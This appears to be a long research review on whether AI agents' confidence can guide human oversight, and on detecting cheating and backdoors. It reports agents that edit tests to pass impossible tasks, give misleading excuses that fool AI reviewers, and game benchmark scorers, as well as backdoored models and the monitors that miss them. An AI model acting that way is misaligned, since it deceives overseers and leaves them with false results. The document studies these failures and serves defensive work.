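For the first stage, they compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge by accepting statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate as a judge. If it misjudges 10 percent of an even mix of valid and invalid statements, at least about 20 percent of what it writes will be false. The bound is useful when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, and the model is well calibrated.

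Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. After the first stage of training, the model's rate of false statements about such facts should be at least the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

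Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. This is Song and colleagues' scoring rule with no penalty for a wrong answer, so a model gains nothing by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising admissions of uncertainty, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones that reward guessing.

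"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains convincingly why models guess, but only partly explains their confident errors. In its opening example, a model asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday gave three different wrong dates. A trigger that compares repeated answers would have caught that easily. The grading the paper describes also rewards giving an answer whether or not the model sounds sure, so a guess with a stated confidence of 10 percent would earn the same marks as one stated with certainty.

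Training on human preferences may be what makes models sound sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers and that models learn to produce them. The certainty measurements fit this explanation. About a fifth of the wrong answers from a base Mistral model had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of those from the instruction-trained version had a probability of at least 0.9. Instruction training changes many things at once, however, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of raters' preferences.

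Althoubi provides better evidence on why wrong answers repeat. He compared the answers of two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, which does not change their parameters. He drew eight answers to each of 1,171 problems and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model on a set of mathematics problems. The increase remained among problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so it was not just because reasoning had solved the easier ones.

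Reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37 to 14 percent. A model that reasons is therefore the better choice, but when it is wrong, its repeated answers are more likely to agree. This could help explain why so many of recent models' errors are consistent, though Althoubi's controlled comparison covers only two fairly small models.

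Tan and colleagues suggest that some self-consistent errors come from popular misconceptions in the training text. Models from different companies share some of these errors, which fits this explanation because much of their training text is probably the same, but nobody in these studies traced an error back to its source. Another cause is specific to multiple-choice tests. Ding shuffled the options and found that part of GPT-4.1's agreement with itself came from a preference for certain positions. JEV also favoured the first option on the cybersecurity questions, but only when its confidence was low, so this preference cannot explain its confident errors.

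A mathematical result suggests that better training will not remove every confident error from models of the present design. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) consider a model that must copy a string of zeros and ones. In the common type of transformer, the design behind most language models, changing one symbol in a very long input barely changes the output probabilities. If a model confidently copies a long enough string of zeros, it will therefore still write a zero when the last symbol is changed to a one, with nearly the same confidence. Tests on a small purpose-built model and on Google's Gemma 3 followed this pattern, with some noise in the Gemma results. The proof implies that a model of this type that confidently copies some arbitrarily long strings will make confident mistakes on others. It concerns very long inputs and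 gives no estimate of how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

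## Experiments on agents that judge their own work

An agent may take dozens of actions before it reports that a job is done. Its confidence then has to cover the whole sequence, including whether it understood the task, changed the right files and broke nothing else. That is harder to judge than a single answer, and coding agents have judged it badly in experiments so far.

### Predictions before, during and after the work

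*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* describes a test on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real programming problems whose fixes change 107 lines across four files on average. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. Separate agents running on the same models estimated the chance of success at several points:

- Before the work, the estimator saw the task and could read the code, but could not run or change it.
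- During the work, it saw the steps taken so far, at 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way through.
- After the work, it saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code) and could read the altered files, but could not see the results of the tests that would decide the matter.
- A bug-hunting version saw the same finished patch, with instructions to look for faults before giving an estimate.

The table gives the average predicted success, with the AUROC in brackets.

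| When the estimate was made | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| 25% of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% of the way through | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
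| After the work, hunting for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |

After finishing the tasks, Gemini predicted a 77 percent success rate, but its actual rate was 22 percent. An overseer who knew its record could correct for this overconfidence, but not for the low AUROCs, which show that confidence did little to separate successes from failures. Confidence on successful patches overlapped almost completely with confidence on failed ones, and most of Gemini's estimates were near 100 percent in both cases. Across all models and methods, 62 percent of the predictions on failed tasks put the chance of success at 70 percent or higher.

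Suppose an overseer has time to review 20 of Gemini's 100 patches, of which 78 are bad. Gemini's confidence is so uninformative that the 20 patches with the lowest confidence would contain about 16 bad ones, as would the 20 with the highest confidence or 20 picked at random. An overseer who knew that only 22 percent of the patches worked would, however, review all of them, as Chow's rule requires at the earlier prices. Choosing which patches to review matters more once agents improve and bad patches become scarce.

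The estimates agents made during the work fell as they went on, whether they ended up succeeding or failing. Claude's average dropped from 58 to 17 percent. The averages for successes and failures stayed within five points of each other throughout, and Claude's estimates fell slightly further on the tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). An overseer who stepped in whenever Claude lost confidence would have interrupted nearly every run, and successful runs slightly more often than failed ones.

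For all three models, the estimates made before the work ranked tasks a little better than those made afterwards, though the differences are within the range of chance. In one case, the estimator gave a 45 percent chance of success beforehand because the fix depended on an exact name it could not look up. After reading a plausible patch, it raised this to 82 percent, and the patch failed. A tidy patch may distract the estimator from what made the task hard. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, the 95 percent interval for GPT-5.2-Codex after the work runs from 0.46 to 0.70, which is consistent with a modest signal but not a strong one. All three models are also about a year old.

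Success here means passing the benchmark's tests. Agents sometimes do this by copying known fixes, but the standard is generous even when they don't. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that software maintainers would have rejected many patches that passed a related benchmark's tests. These maintainers were strict, accepting only 68 percent of the human-written reference patches. Still, the agents' overconfidence would probably look worse if success meant writing a patch that a maintainer would accept.

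### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

Telling the estimator to look for bugs reduced overconfidence for every model, but raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52. Sometimes the lower estimate came from finding a real bug, as with a failed patch that added one line to a library catalogue's code. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85 percent chance of being correct because the change looked reasonable. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25 percent because another function would drop the new field before anyone saw it.

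For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the bug-hunting instruction mostly lowered the reviewer's estimates overall, by an average of 11 points for patches that worked and 12 points for patches that didn't. This improved calibration, because the estimates had been much too high, but it didn't improve the ranking of patches. Rescaling the ordinary estimates to match past results improved calibration far more. It cut the average error from 42 points to 1, while the bug-hunting instruction cut it only to 30.

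A drop in confidence of this kind barely improves a trigger, because it leaves the patches ranked in nearly the same order. An overseer who reviews anything below 70 percent could have got the same result without the drop by raising the threshold to 82 percent. A high-confidence trigger would fire less often but would be no better at selecting patches for review.

Gemini and Claude may differ from GPT. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. If those differences are real, the models are finding actual faults, and a patch that keeps a high estimate afterwards deserves some trust. Neither difference is statistically significant, so an overseer should test a bug-finding prompt on past cases with known outcomes before adopting it. The test should measure AUROC, because better calibration alone could come from a uniform drop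 like GPT's.

Comparing models from different companies was a useful check on single answers, but it helped less when agents judged their own work. Before the work began, all three models agreed in 87 percent of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs, they agreed in 44 percent of cases and were right in 38 percent of those. Having one company's model review another's patches didn't remove the overconfidence either. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, and both were too optimistic about both sets of patches.

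### Letting the agent decide when to escalate

Many agents don't report a confidence score and instead either go ahead or ask. That decision depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to be right and on how sure it needs to be before acting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the two separately in eight models.

The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. A hint gave the accuracy of a simple rule on cases of that kind, for example 91 percent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the hint to find the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

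The thresholds varied enormously:

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error were about twice as bad as a review, according to the formula 1 − r/e, and GPT-5-nano, from the same company, behaved as if it were eleven times as bad. A threshold over 100 percent comes from extending a fitted line, and means that the model would probably escalate more than half its cases even if the hint gave an accuracy of 100 percent. Model size didn't consistently predict the threshold.

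A model's confidence in its own accuracy did not predict how readily it escalated. Without a hint, Mixtral behaved as if it were right 97 percent of the time, yet it was among the models most ready to escalate. Actual accuracy averaged between 75 and 80 percent, and the models overestimated themselves in 66 percent of the 304 combinations of model and condition. So if an agent rarely asks for help, the overseer can't tell from that alone whether it is good at the task, overconfident, or willing to take risks that fall on others.

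Instructions changed this behaviour, but not reliably. In one set of tests, an error carried four times the penalty of a review, so a model should have asked for review when its confidence was below 75 percent. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62 percent of the time. Telling it the penalties raised that only to 64 percent, and letting it reason at length made no difference, but doing both raised it to 79 percent. GPT-5-mini improved with either change alone, and with both it went from 65 to 87 percent.

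Training worked best. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost of an error and compared the result with the cost of a review. The trained model made essentially every choice correctly, even for film recommendations, which were not in its training. But when they removed the hint, it invented accuracy figures, and its score fell to about 84 percent. It had learned the calculation but not how often it was right. In most real work nobody supplies such a hint, so an overseer would have to compile one from past cases. The experiment also tested only single decisions, whereas an agent in the middle of a long task faces the same choice at each step, with less information.

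### Where confidence does help

Confidence can be useful on some tasks. A small study of 2,004 decisions compared two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four benchmarks. Confidence gave a meaningful signal on the benchmarks with short, definite answers, which covered school mathematics, academic subjects and common misconceptions. It had little value on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. The author trusts the difference between domains more than the exact figures, which seems right given that the study used two models and one software benchmark. An attempt to use agreement among repeated answers instead of confidence covered only 110 cases, which is too few to support a conclusion.

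Even in question answering, confidence predicts correctness better for some models and subjects than for others. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) gives AUROCs for 33 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.76 on applied subjects but 0.50, no better than guessing, on social science. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.87 and 0.81 on the same two. An overseer who had tested a model's confidence on one subject would therefore know little about how reliable it was on another.

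An ordinary uncertainty trigger, which sends low-scoring answers to a person, can catch most errors if the score is good enough. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a component trained to predict whether an agent's answers are right gives each answer a score. Sending everything below 0.53 to a person left 62 percent of the work automated, at 95 percent accuracy. Of the answers in the review queue, 43 percent were wrong, compared with 19 percent overall, so the queue held about 84 percent of all the errors. A high-confidence trigger would add little there. A random forest, a standard statistical method, did much worse at the same accuracy target. It automated only 23 percent of the work, and 24 percent of its queue was wrong, hardly better than picking answers at random.

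An overseer who steps in only when an AI reviewer reports low confidence in its assessment of another agent's work may almost never step in. In *K-Bench* (2026), three newer models judged agents' work on real scientific requests and reported confidence below 0.7 in only 72 of 4,806 assessments. A trigger at that threshold would send 1.5 percent of the assessments to a person.

Some AI reviewers are less confident when they are wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares models' confidence when they wrongly rejected a correct recommendation with their confidence when they rightly accepted one. Average confidence was 14 points lower in the wrong cases for Claude Opus 4.6 and 16 points lower for Gemma 3 27B. For one Qwen model, the averages were 94.4 in the wrong cases and 94.9 in the right ones. That gap is measurable but too small for any confidence threshold to be useful, and this model had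 the most severe over-rejection.

Cut-offs don't transfer between reviewers either. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI systems for safety, had 16 models score the severity of 2,904 coding-agent runs from 1 to 10, after planting faults such as exposed passwords. Some models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, tended to score harshly, while Claude models tended to score more mildly. A rule that sends every run scored 7 or higher to a person would therefore give people a different number of runs to review if the reviewing model changed, even if the agents behaved the same.

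### Reading success from the model's internal activity

An agent's internal activity might indicate whether it succeeded even when its stated confidence does not. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested this in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, using three open coding models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The tasks were short, with at most ten turns of shell commands, database queries or Python. The researchers averaged the model's internal states from the end of each action in a run, then trained a simple classifier to predict from that average whether the run had succeeded.

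This probe reached AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 across the nine combinations of model and task type, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for token probabilities and 0.58 to 0.80 for a stronger method based on how those probabilities changed over the run. Mammen and colleagues also measured how far the internal state moved from step to step, which usually did somewhat worse than the probe. Once trained, the probe takes almost no extra computation, since the model produces these states anyway. But it requires past runs with known outcomes and access to the model's internals.

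A probe could score well just by recognising hard tasks, without detecting anything about the particular run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information about the runs, and gives every attempt the failure rate of its task, gets an AUROC of 0.90 over all twenty attempts, but it does no better than chance at telling failures from successes on the same task.

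They then reanalysed large collections of repeated attempts, comparing successes and failures by the same agent on the same task. Early in a run, the predictors they tested had an AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.55. Their own probes of internal activity in two open models averaged 0.51. Prediction improved later in the run, reaching 0.60 after ten turns in one collection, but mainly for weaker agents. Among 17 models on one benchmark, the AUROC for predicting failure was 0.83 for the weakest model, but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. This is only a correlation, but it gives little reason to hope that better agents will be easier to monitor.

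They estimate that stopping doomed runs early would start to save resources only at an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93. They got this estimate by replaying recorded runs under a fixed computing budget, so we can't tell from it when asking a person for help would be worthwhile. Their internal probes used at most the first ten turns, whereas Mammen's used the whole of a short run, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Mammen and colleagues had only one attempt per task, so we can't tell from their data how much of the probe's success came from task difficulty.

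Recognising hard tasks is itself useful for choosing which finished work to review, because the overseer usually has one attempt at each task and wants to know which attempts probably failed. But there are simpler ways to predict failure. On the benchmark with 17 models, the record of a model's other attempts at the same task predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.73 for features of the run itself and 0.92 for both combined. For a task with no history, labels for its difficulty and subject alone reached 0.83. Neither the record nor the labels can identify a run that went wrong on an easy task, where an agent's high confidence would do the most harm.

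#### Training an agent to predict its own outcome

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) instead tried to improve the agent's stated confidence. At every step, the agent reported an estimate, c, of its chance of eventually completing the task. Training rewarded it with 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that expects to succeed 30 percent of the time gets the highest average reward by reporting 0.3, so the reward favours honest estimates.

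On recorded runs of a 7-billion-parameter model in three text environments, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85, but in two of the three, a predictor that used only the step number and output length did even better. The live tests are more convincing because Hathidara could control for those two factors. In simulated household tasks, the agent succeeded on about 20 percent of attempts. Of the 10 percent of early steps where it was most confident, 56 to 66 percent belonged to successful attempts, up from 49 percent before training.

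Again the gain came from recognising which tasks the agent would fail. Training did not make the agent better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same household task, though it did improve somewhat at this early in attempts at a text game. Within the most confident tenth, higher confidence did not reliably mean more success, and the highest band was overconfident even after training. Hathidara advises relying on a broad band of high confidence rather than the very highest values. These results are a modest argument against exempting an agent's surest steps from spot checks, but they are not evidence that those steps fail more often than the rest.

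### Better information and a way to check

Agents also judge their work better when they know more about the task. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 18,000 times on scientific tasks that required finding and running a specialist model, such as one that estimates the distance of galaxies from images. They varied what the agents knew, how much time they had, whether they reasoned, how firmly they were prompted to verify their answers, and which model they used. The agents also predicted their own scores when asked.

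On average, these predictions were too high. Giving the agents more information reduced the error, raised their scores and cut costs. The error fell most when they received a full recipe for the task. Telling them not to submit anything until their checks were convincing did very little. The share of runs that compared the answer with some kind of reference data was 22 percent with this instruction and 19 percent without it. About three-quarters checked only that the answer had the right format.

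Wiedmann and colleagues then gave the agents a tool that scored their current answer against the correct solution. The share of runs with a real check roughly tripled compared with prompting alone, whichever prompt the agents were given, and the error in their predictions fell sharply. This is a best case, because nobody has the correct solution in real work. A practical tool would have to use something weaker, such as a small set of examples with known answers. An agent can also game such a tool by adjusting its answer until the score goes up, which happened in 4.4 percent of runs. The study didn't report whether the improved predictions were better at separating good runs from bad ones.

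On one task, an astronomy quiz, the agents did far worse than they could have without noticing. Their own model scored 97 percent unaided and the specialist scored 67 percent, but the agents used the specialist in 99.8 percent of runs and averaged 69 percent. Even the scoring tool didn't help much. An overseer with the specialist's past record could have spotted the mistake from the choice of tool, without asking the agent how sure it was.

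The coding results matter most for the proposal to review confident outputs. A better agent than those in the SWE-bench Pro experiment might get 90 patches out of 100 right. If its confidence is unrelated to whether a patch is right, reviewing either the 20 least confident or the 20 most confident patches will find about two of the ten bad ones. A held-out test that fails 60 percent of bad patches and 5 percent of good ones would flag ten or eleven patches, six of them bad, and reviewing those would take about half the time. Moving the confidence threshold cannot produce an improvement like that, so an overseer of such an agent should put the effort into a different signal.

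## Experiments with planted shortcuts, backdoors and impossible tests

Measuring how well a signal identifies bad results requires knowing which results are bad. In ordinary work, finding out takes expensive review, and reviewers miss some faults. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the fault themselves, for instance by writing a test that a program can pass only by cheating or by leaving the answer where a model can find it. They then know which successes are false and can count how many a detector catches.

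### Tests that contradict the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for coding tasks from two existing benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected answer, so that a function that should return 2 had to return 3. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the correct test and added a copy that required a different answer. They told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any agent that passed the tests had therefore broken the instructions.

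This is the extreme case of the earlier calculation about a perfect score on fifty tests. An honest system cannot pass, so a pass proves cheating, however rare cheating is. This holds only if the altered tests are impossible. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations. For the tasks from SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test on the known correct fix and on the unchanged code. They discarded 8.8 percent of the one-off tests and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones because one of the two passed. They did not check the altered tests for the LiveCodeBench contest problems because they had no standard solutions for them.

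On the one-off SWE-bench tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, the cheating rates were 76 percent for GPT-5, 70 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, 48 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39 percent for o3. These are all old models now. On the one-off contest problems, GPT-5 cheated 2.9 percent of the time. Many agents edited the tests. GPT-5 once satisfied two contradictory tests by returning a special object that counted as equal to any string.

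Small changes to the set-up had large effects on these rates. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with a loose prompt and 1 percent with the strictest one. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also made agents worse at the unaltered tasks. The change most relevant to escalation was letting an agent stop and flag the task for a human, which cut GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. It reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

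Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) object in *EvilGenie* that many of the recorded cheats corrected a wrong test, which a programmer might welcome. The agents still disobeyed an explicit instruction, so the results show a fault. But the 76 percent figure does not estimate how often GPT-5 would cheat on a task it could do.

An overseer could mix a few impossible tasks into an agent's ordinary work. An agent that cheats on 5 percent of such tasks has a 95 percent chance of passing at least one out of 60. A pass would reveal a tendency to cheat, but not which of the agent's ordinary results are false.

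#### How many cheats an AI reviewer finds

Zhong and colleagues also used the planted tests to measure how well AI reviewers catch cheating. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 the transcripts of 193 successful cheats on contest problems and 2,371 on SWE-bench tasks. The reviewers caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheats on contest problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files, Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 percent and Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 percent.

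The false-alarm rate is harder to measure. The reviewers also flagged some successful runs on the unaltered tasks, but Zhong and colleagues read a sample of these and found that most involved cheating too. They therefore treat the share of successful runs flagged on the unaltered tasks as an upper limit on the false-alarm rate.

The agent gave plausible excuses for some of the cheats that the reviewer missed. In one task, the agent had to make a program use the new names for two database settings, but the altered test required the old ones. The agent wrote code that passed the altered test and described this as backward compatibility, and the reviewer accepted the explanation. Unlike a test, a reviewer who reads the agent's account of its work can be persuaded by it.

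### Held-out tests, file edits and AI judges

*EvilGenie* compares three detectors on problems that are nearly all solvable. Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard contest problems in a folder that also contained the tests and expected answers. An agent could copy the answers into its program or change the testing script. Nine problems were ambiguous, meaning their tests rejected some correct answers or were wrong.

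Coding agents built on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 145 unambiguous problems and nine ambiguous ones. Between 0.7 and 2.1 percent of runs on the unambiguous problems involved reward hacking, compared with between 22 and 44 percent of runs on the ambiguous ones.

**Held-out tests.** Gabor and colleagues withheld 30 percent of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and flagged any program that passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. This flagged 14 programs in 462 runs. Seven were reward hacks, and three were heuristic solutions, which fit many cases without solving the general problem. The other four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Those four were about 1.5 percent of the honest programs that passed the visible tests. Each failed only one held-out test, so a second failure would be a good reason to examine a program more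 closely.

The held-out tests missed about half of the reward hacks. Some hacked programs passed these tests, mostly on ambiguous problems. The check didn't cover others because they failed the visible tests, for example when Claude copied in only a few of the expected answers.

The detector for edits to the test files fired six times, always on Gemini. In five cases the agent had deleted the testing script after passing, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth it had edited the script and, among other changes, removed the time limit. An overseer would want to know about this conduct, but all six programs were correct. The detector cannot detect answers copied into the program itself.

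An AI judge read the problem and the finished program and decided whether the solution was legitimate. GPT-5 as the judge had a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent and missed 2 of 12 hacks, both on one problem with an incorrect test. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes. Gabor and colleagues conclude that AI judges work best and that held-out tests add little to them.

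That conclusion fits short contest programs, but it may overstate how well the judges catch hacks. People reviewed the runs that at least one detector had flagged and spot-checked a few others, so a hack that fooled every detector would usually count as honest work. The impossible tests avoid this problem, and when they were used on SWE-bench, the best reviewer missed more than a third of the cheats.

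Gabor and colleagues compare their figures with METR's evaluation of GPT-5 on more complex tasks, where 18 of 789 runs were reward hacks. METR's judge also missed 17 percent of hacks, but its false-alarm rate was 4.6 percent. At those rates, a person who read every flagged run would find about 15 hacks and 35 honest runs. Reading flagged runs is a far better use of time than reading runs at random, because only about one in 44 of all runs was a hack.

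### Perfect benchmark scores without doing the tasks

An agent that can attack the scoring system can cheat on many tasks at once. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to study a benchmark, list its weaknesses and write a program that gets the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The program may use only the information and actions available to an ordinary agent during the test.

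Researchers ran BenchJack on ten popular agent benchmarks covering software engineering, web browsing, office-style computer use and other work. It produced near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. It also listed 219 separate flaws. The most damaging were basic design choices, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same environment, or having the scorer rely on a result that the agent could alter. A flaw of this kind usually affects every task in the benchmark.

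One round of patches stopped nearly all of the original attacks, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Two more rounds brought that share below 10 percent on all four, and to zero on two of them. The other benchmarks need a new design.

Wang, Li and colleagues told their tool to cheat, so the result does not show how often agents cheat unprompted. It does show that a perfect score on these benchmarks is not, by itself, evidence of ability. In the hidden-failure model, this means that a route to a perfect score exists whatever the agent's ability, and the overseer still has to estimate how likely the agent is to have taken it. The overseer cannot estimate this from the scores, but might be able to by inspecting what the agent did to the scorer.

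### Reward that arrives too early in the reasoning

If cheating takes less work than the task, a cheating model should have its answer ready sooner than an honest one. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in TRACE, a detector for models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

1. Take a finished chain of reasoning and cut it off at several points, for example after 25, 50 and 75 percent of its length.
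2. At each point, force the model to answer immediately. For mathematics problems, do this five times.
3. Calculate the average reward at each point and plot it against the share of the reasoning used.
4. Measure the area under the curve. A large area means that the model could have earned the reward early.

In an invented example, an honest model's average reward is 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of its reasoning. The area under this curve is about 0.28. A model that has found the answer in the question might score 0.8 at the start and 1 from then on, which gives an area of about 0.98. TRACE flags a response if its area exceeds the average for the same model before training, on the assumption that the model was not yet cheating.

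Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained small models on mathematics and programming problems with planted loopholes. One loophole was a number printed before a mathematics question that looked like a problem number but was the correct answer. Another was a scorer that accepted any negative number. To identify hacks, they removed the loophole or replaced the planted answer with a wrong one, then checked whether the model still succeeded.

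The trained models rarely mentioned the loophole. One reached a wrong total on a counting problem, then presented the number it had seen in the question as a correction. A larger model had trouble spotting the problem when it read this kind of reasoning, but cutting the reasoning short showed that the planted answer had been available from the start.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of hacks found with the share of flags that are correct. When they looked for hacks by a single model on mathematics problems, TRACE scored close to a perfect 1.0, and the model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the other model scored below 0.1. An F1 of 0.6 could mean finding 60 percent of hacks with 40 percent of flags false, or finding 90 percent of hacks with more than half of flags false. An overseer would need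 to know which before deciding whether the reviews were practical.

The length of the reasoning didn't help distinguish cheating models from honest ones, because it changed in much the same way in both. A high TRACE score can have causes other than cheating. Some models keep writing long after they have reached the answer, and a model that finds a problem easy may not need its written reasoning at all. Wang, Joshi and colleagues observed that models relied less on their reasoning when they had trained on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because they could guess from the options. The honest models in their experiments kept low TRACE scores as they improved, but the problems were hard. A much more capable model might get a high TRACE score on the same problems without cheating.

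The researchers also used TRACE to search for an unknown loophole. They sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model what distinguished them, and it correctly identified the planted answers. However, their prompt had already told the model that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, which makes the result less impressive.

### Confidence that never wavers

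A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare word or a style of writing, and then produces the output the attacker chose. Unusually high confidence is a direct sign of a backdoor.

STRIP, a 2019 defence designed for classifiers, was an early use of this idea. It mixes an input with other inputs and measures how much the predictions vary. Overlaying other pictures on an ordinary picture of a cat should produce varied predictions. If the picture contains a trigger, the model may give the attacker's label every time, so the entropy of the predictions is abnormally low. The method requires many runs for each input, which is slow for a large language model, and a language model has no short list of labels to compare.

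*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the same rigidity in a single run. When a model writes ordinary text, it regularly reaches a point where several words would do, and the probability of its top choice drops. A backdoored model reciting the attacker's sentence hardly ever reaches such a point. ConfGuard therefore raises an alarm when more than ten consecutive tokens each have a probability above 0.99.

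The model memorizes the attacker's target sentence because training repeats it so often. If an attacker puts the same sentence into 10 percent of 10,000 training examples and the model goes through them three times, it trains on that sentence 3,000 times, compared with three times for each ordinary example.

The table gives results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, averaged over five ways of triggering the backdoor. The ranges cover three datasets. ONION removes suspicious words from the input, and CleanGen compares the model with a second, clean one. The perplexity method flags text that is unusually predictable or unpredictable for a language model.

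| Detector | Backdoor outputs detected | False alarms on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ConfGuard | 97 to 99% | 2 to 8% |
| CleanGen | 71 to 94% | 2 to 54% |
| Perplexity | 54 to 90% | 15 to 63% |
| ONION | 4 to 20% | 3 to 10% |

ConfGuard also barely increased the running time, from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. Its results are the strongest so far for any high-confidence trigger, because its cut-off, a run of eleven nearly certain tokens, is rare in normal writing, whereas many models routinely state 95 percent confidence.

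False alarms would still be a burden in practice. Half of the inputs in these tests contained a trigger. If only one in 10,000 did, even the lowest of the three average false-alarm rates, 1.65 percent, would produce about 165 false alarms for every real one. Blocking the output automatically might be tolerable at that rate, but asking a person to review each case would not be.

The attacks were also easy to detect because the attacker's output was a fixed sentence, such as a command to download a program, and the main experiments used heavy poisoning. An attacker who trained the model to express the same harmful idea in many different ways would probably avoid the long runs of certainty.

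### Memorised test items

Repetition can also make a model memorize a benchmark's questions, which inflates its score without any cheating during the test. Memorization is usually measured with perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in a text. A mean probability of 0.5 gives a perplexity of 2, and 0.99 gives about 1.01. If a test item has an unusually low perplexity, the model may have seen it in training.

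Simple or conventional text also has low perplexity, so low perplexity alone is weak evidence that a model memorised a question. It is better to compare the model's perplexity on the original question and on a paraphrase of equal difficulty. A model that has learned the subject should predict both about equally well, while one that memorised the question should predict the original wording noticeably better.

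Wang, Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on how much repetition it takes to produce locked-in confidence. They ran ConfGuard on 2,000 ordinary examples from each dataset that the Llama model had trained on and compared its alarms with those it raised on fresh examples.

| Dataset | Alarms on training examples | Alarms on fresh examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning questions | 2.8% | 1.6% |
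| General chat | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Common-sense questions | 2.2% | 7.8% |

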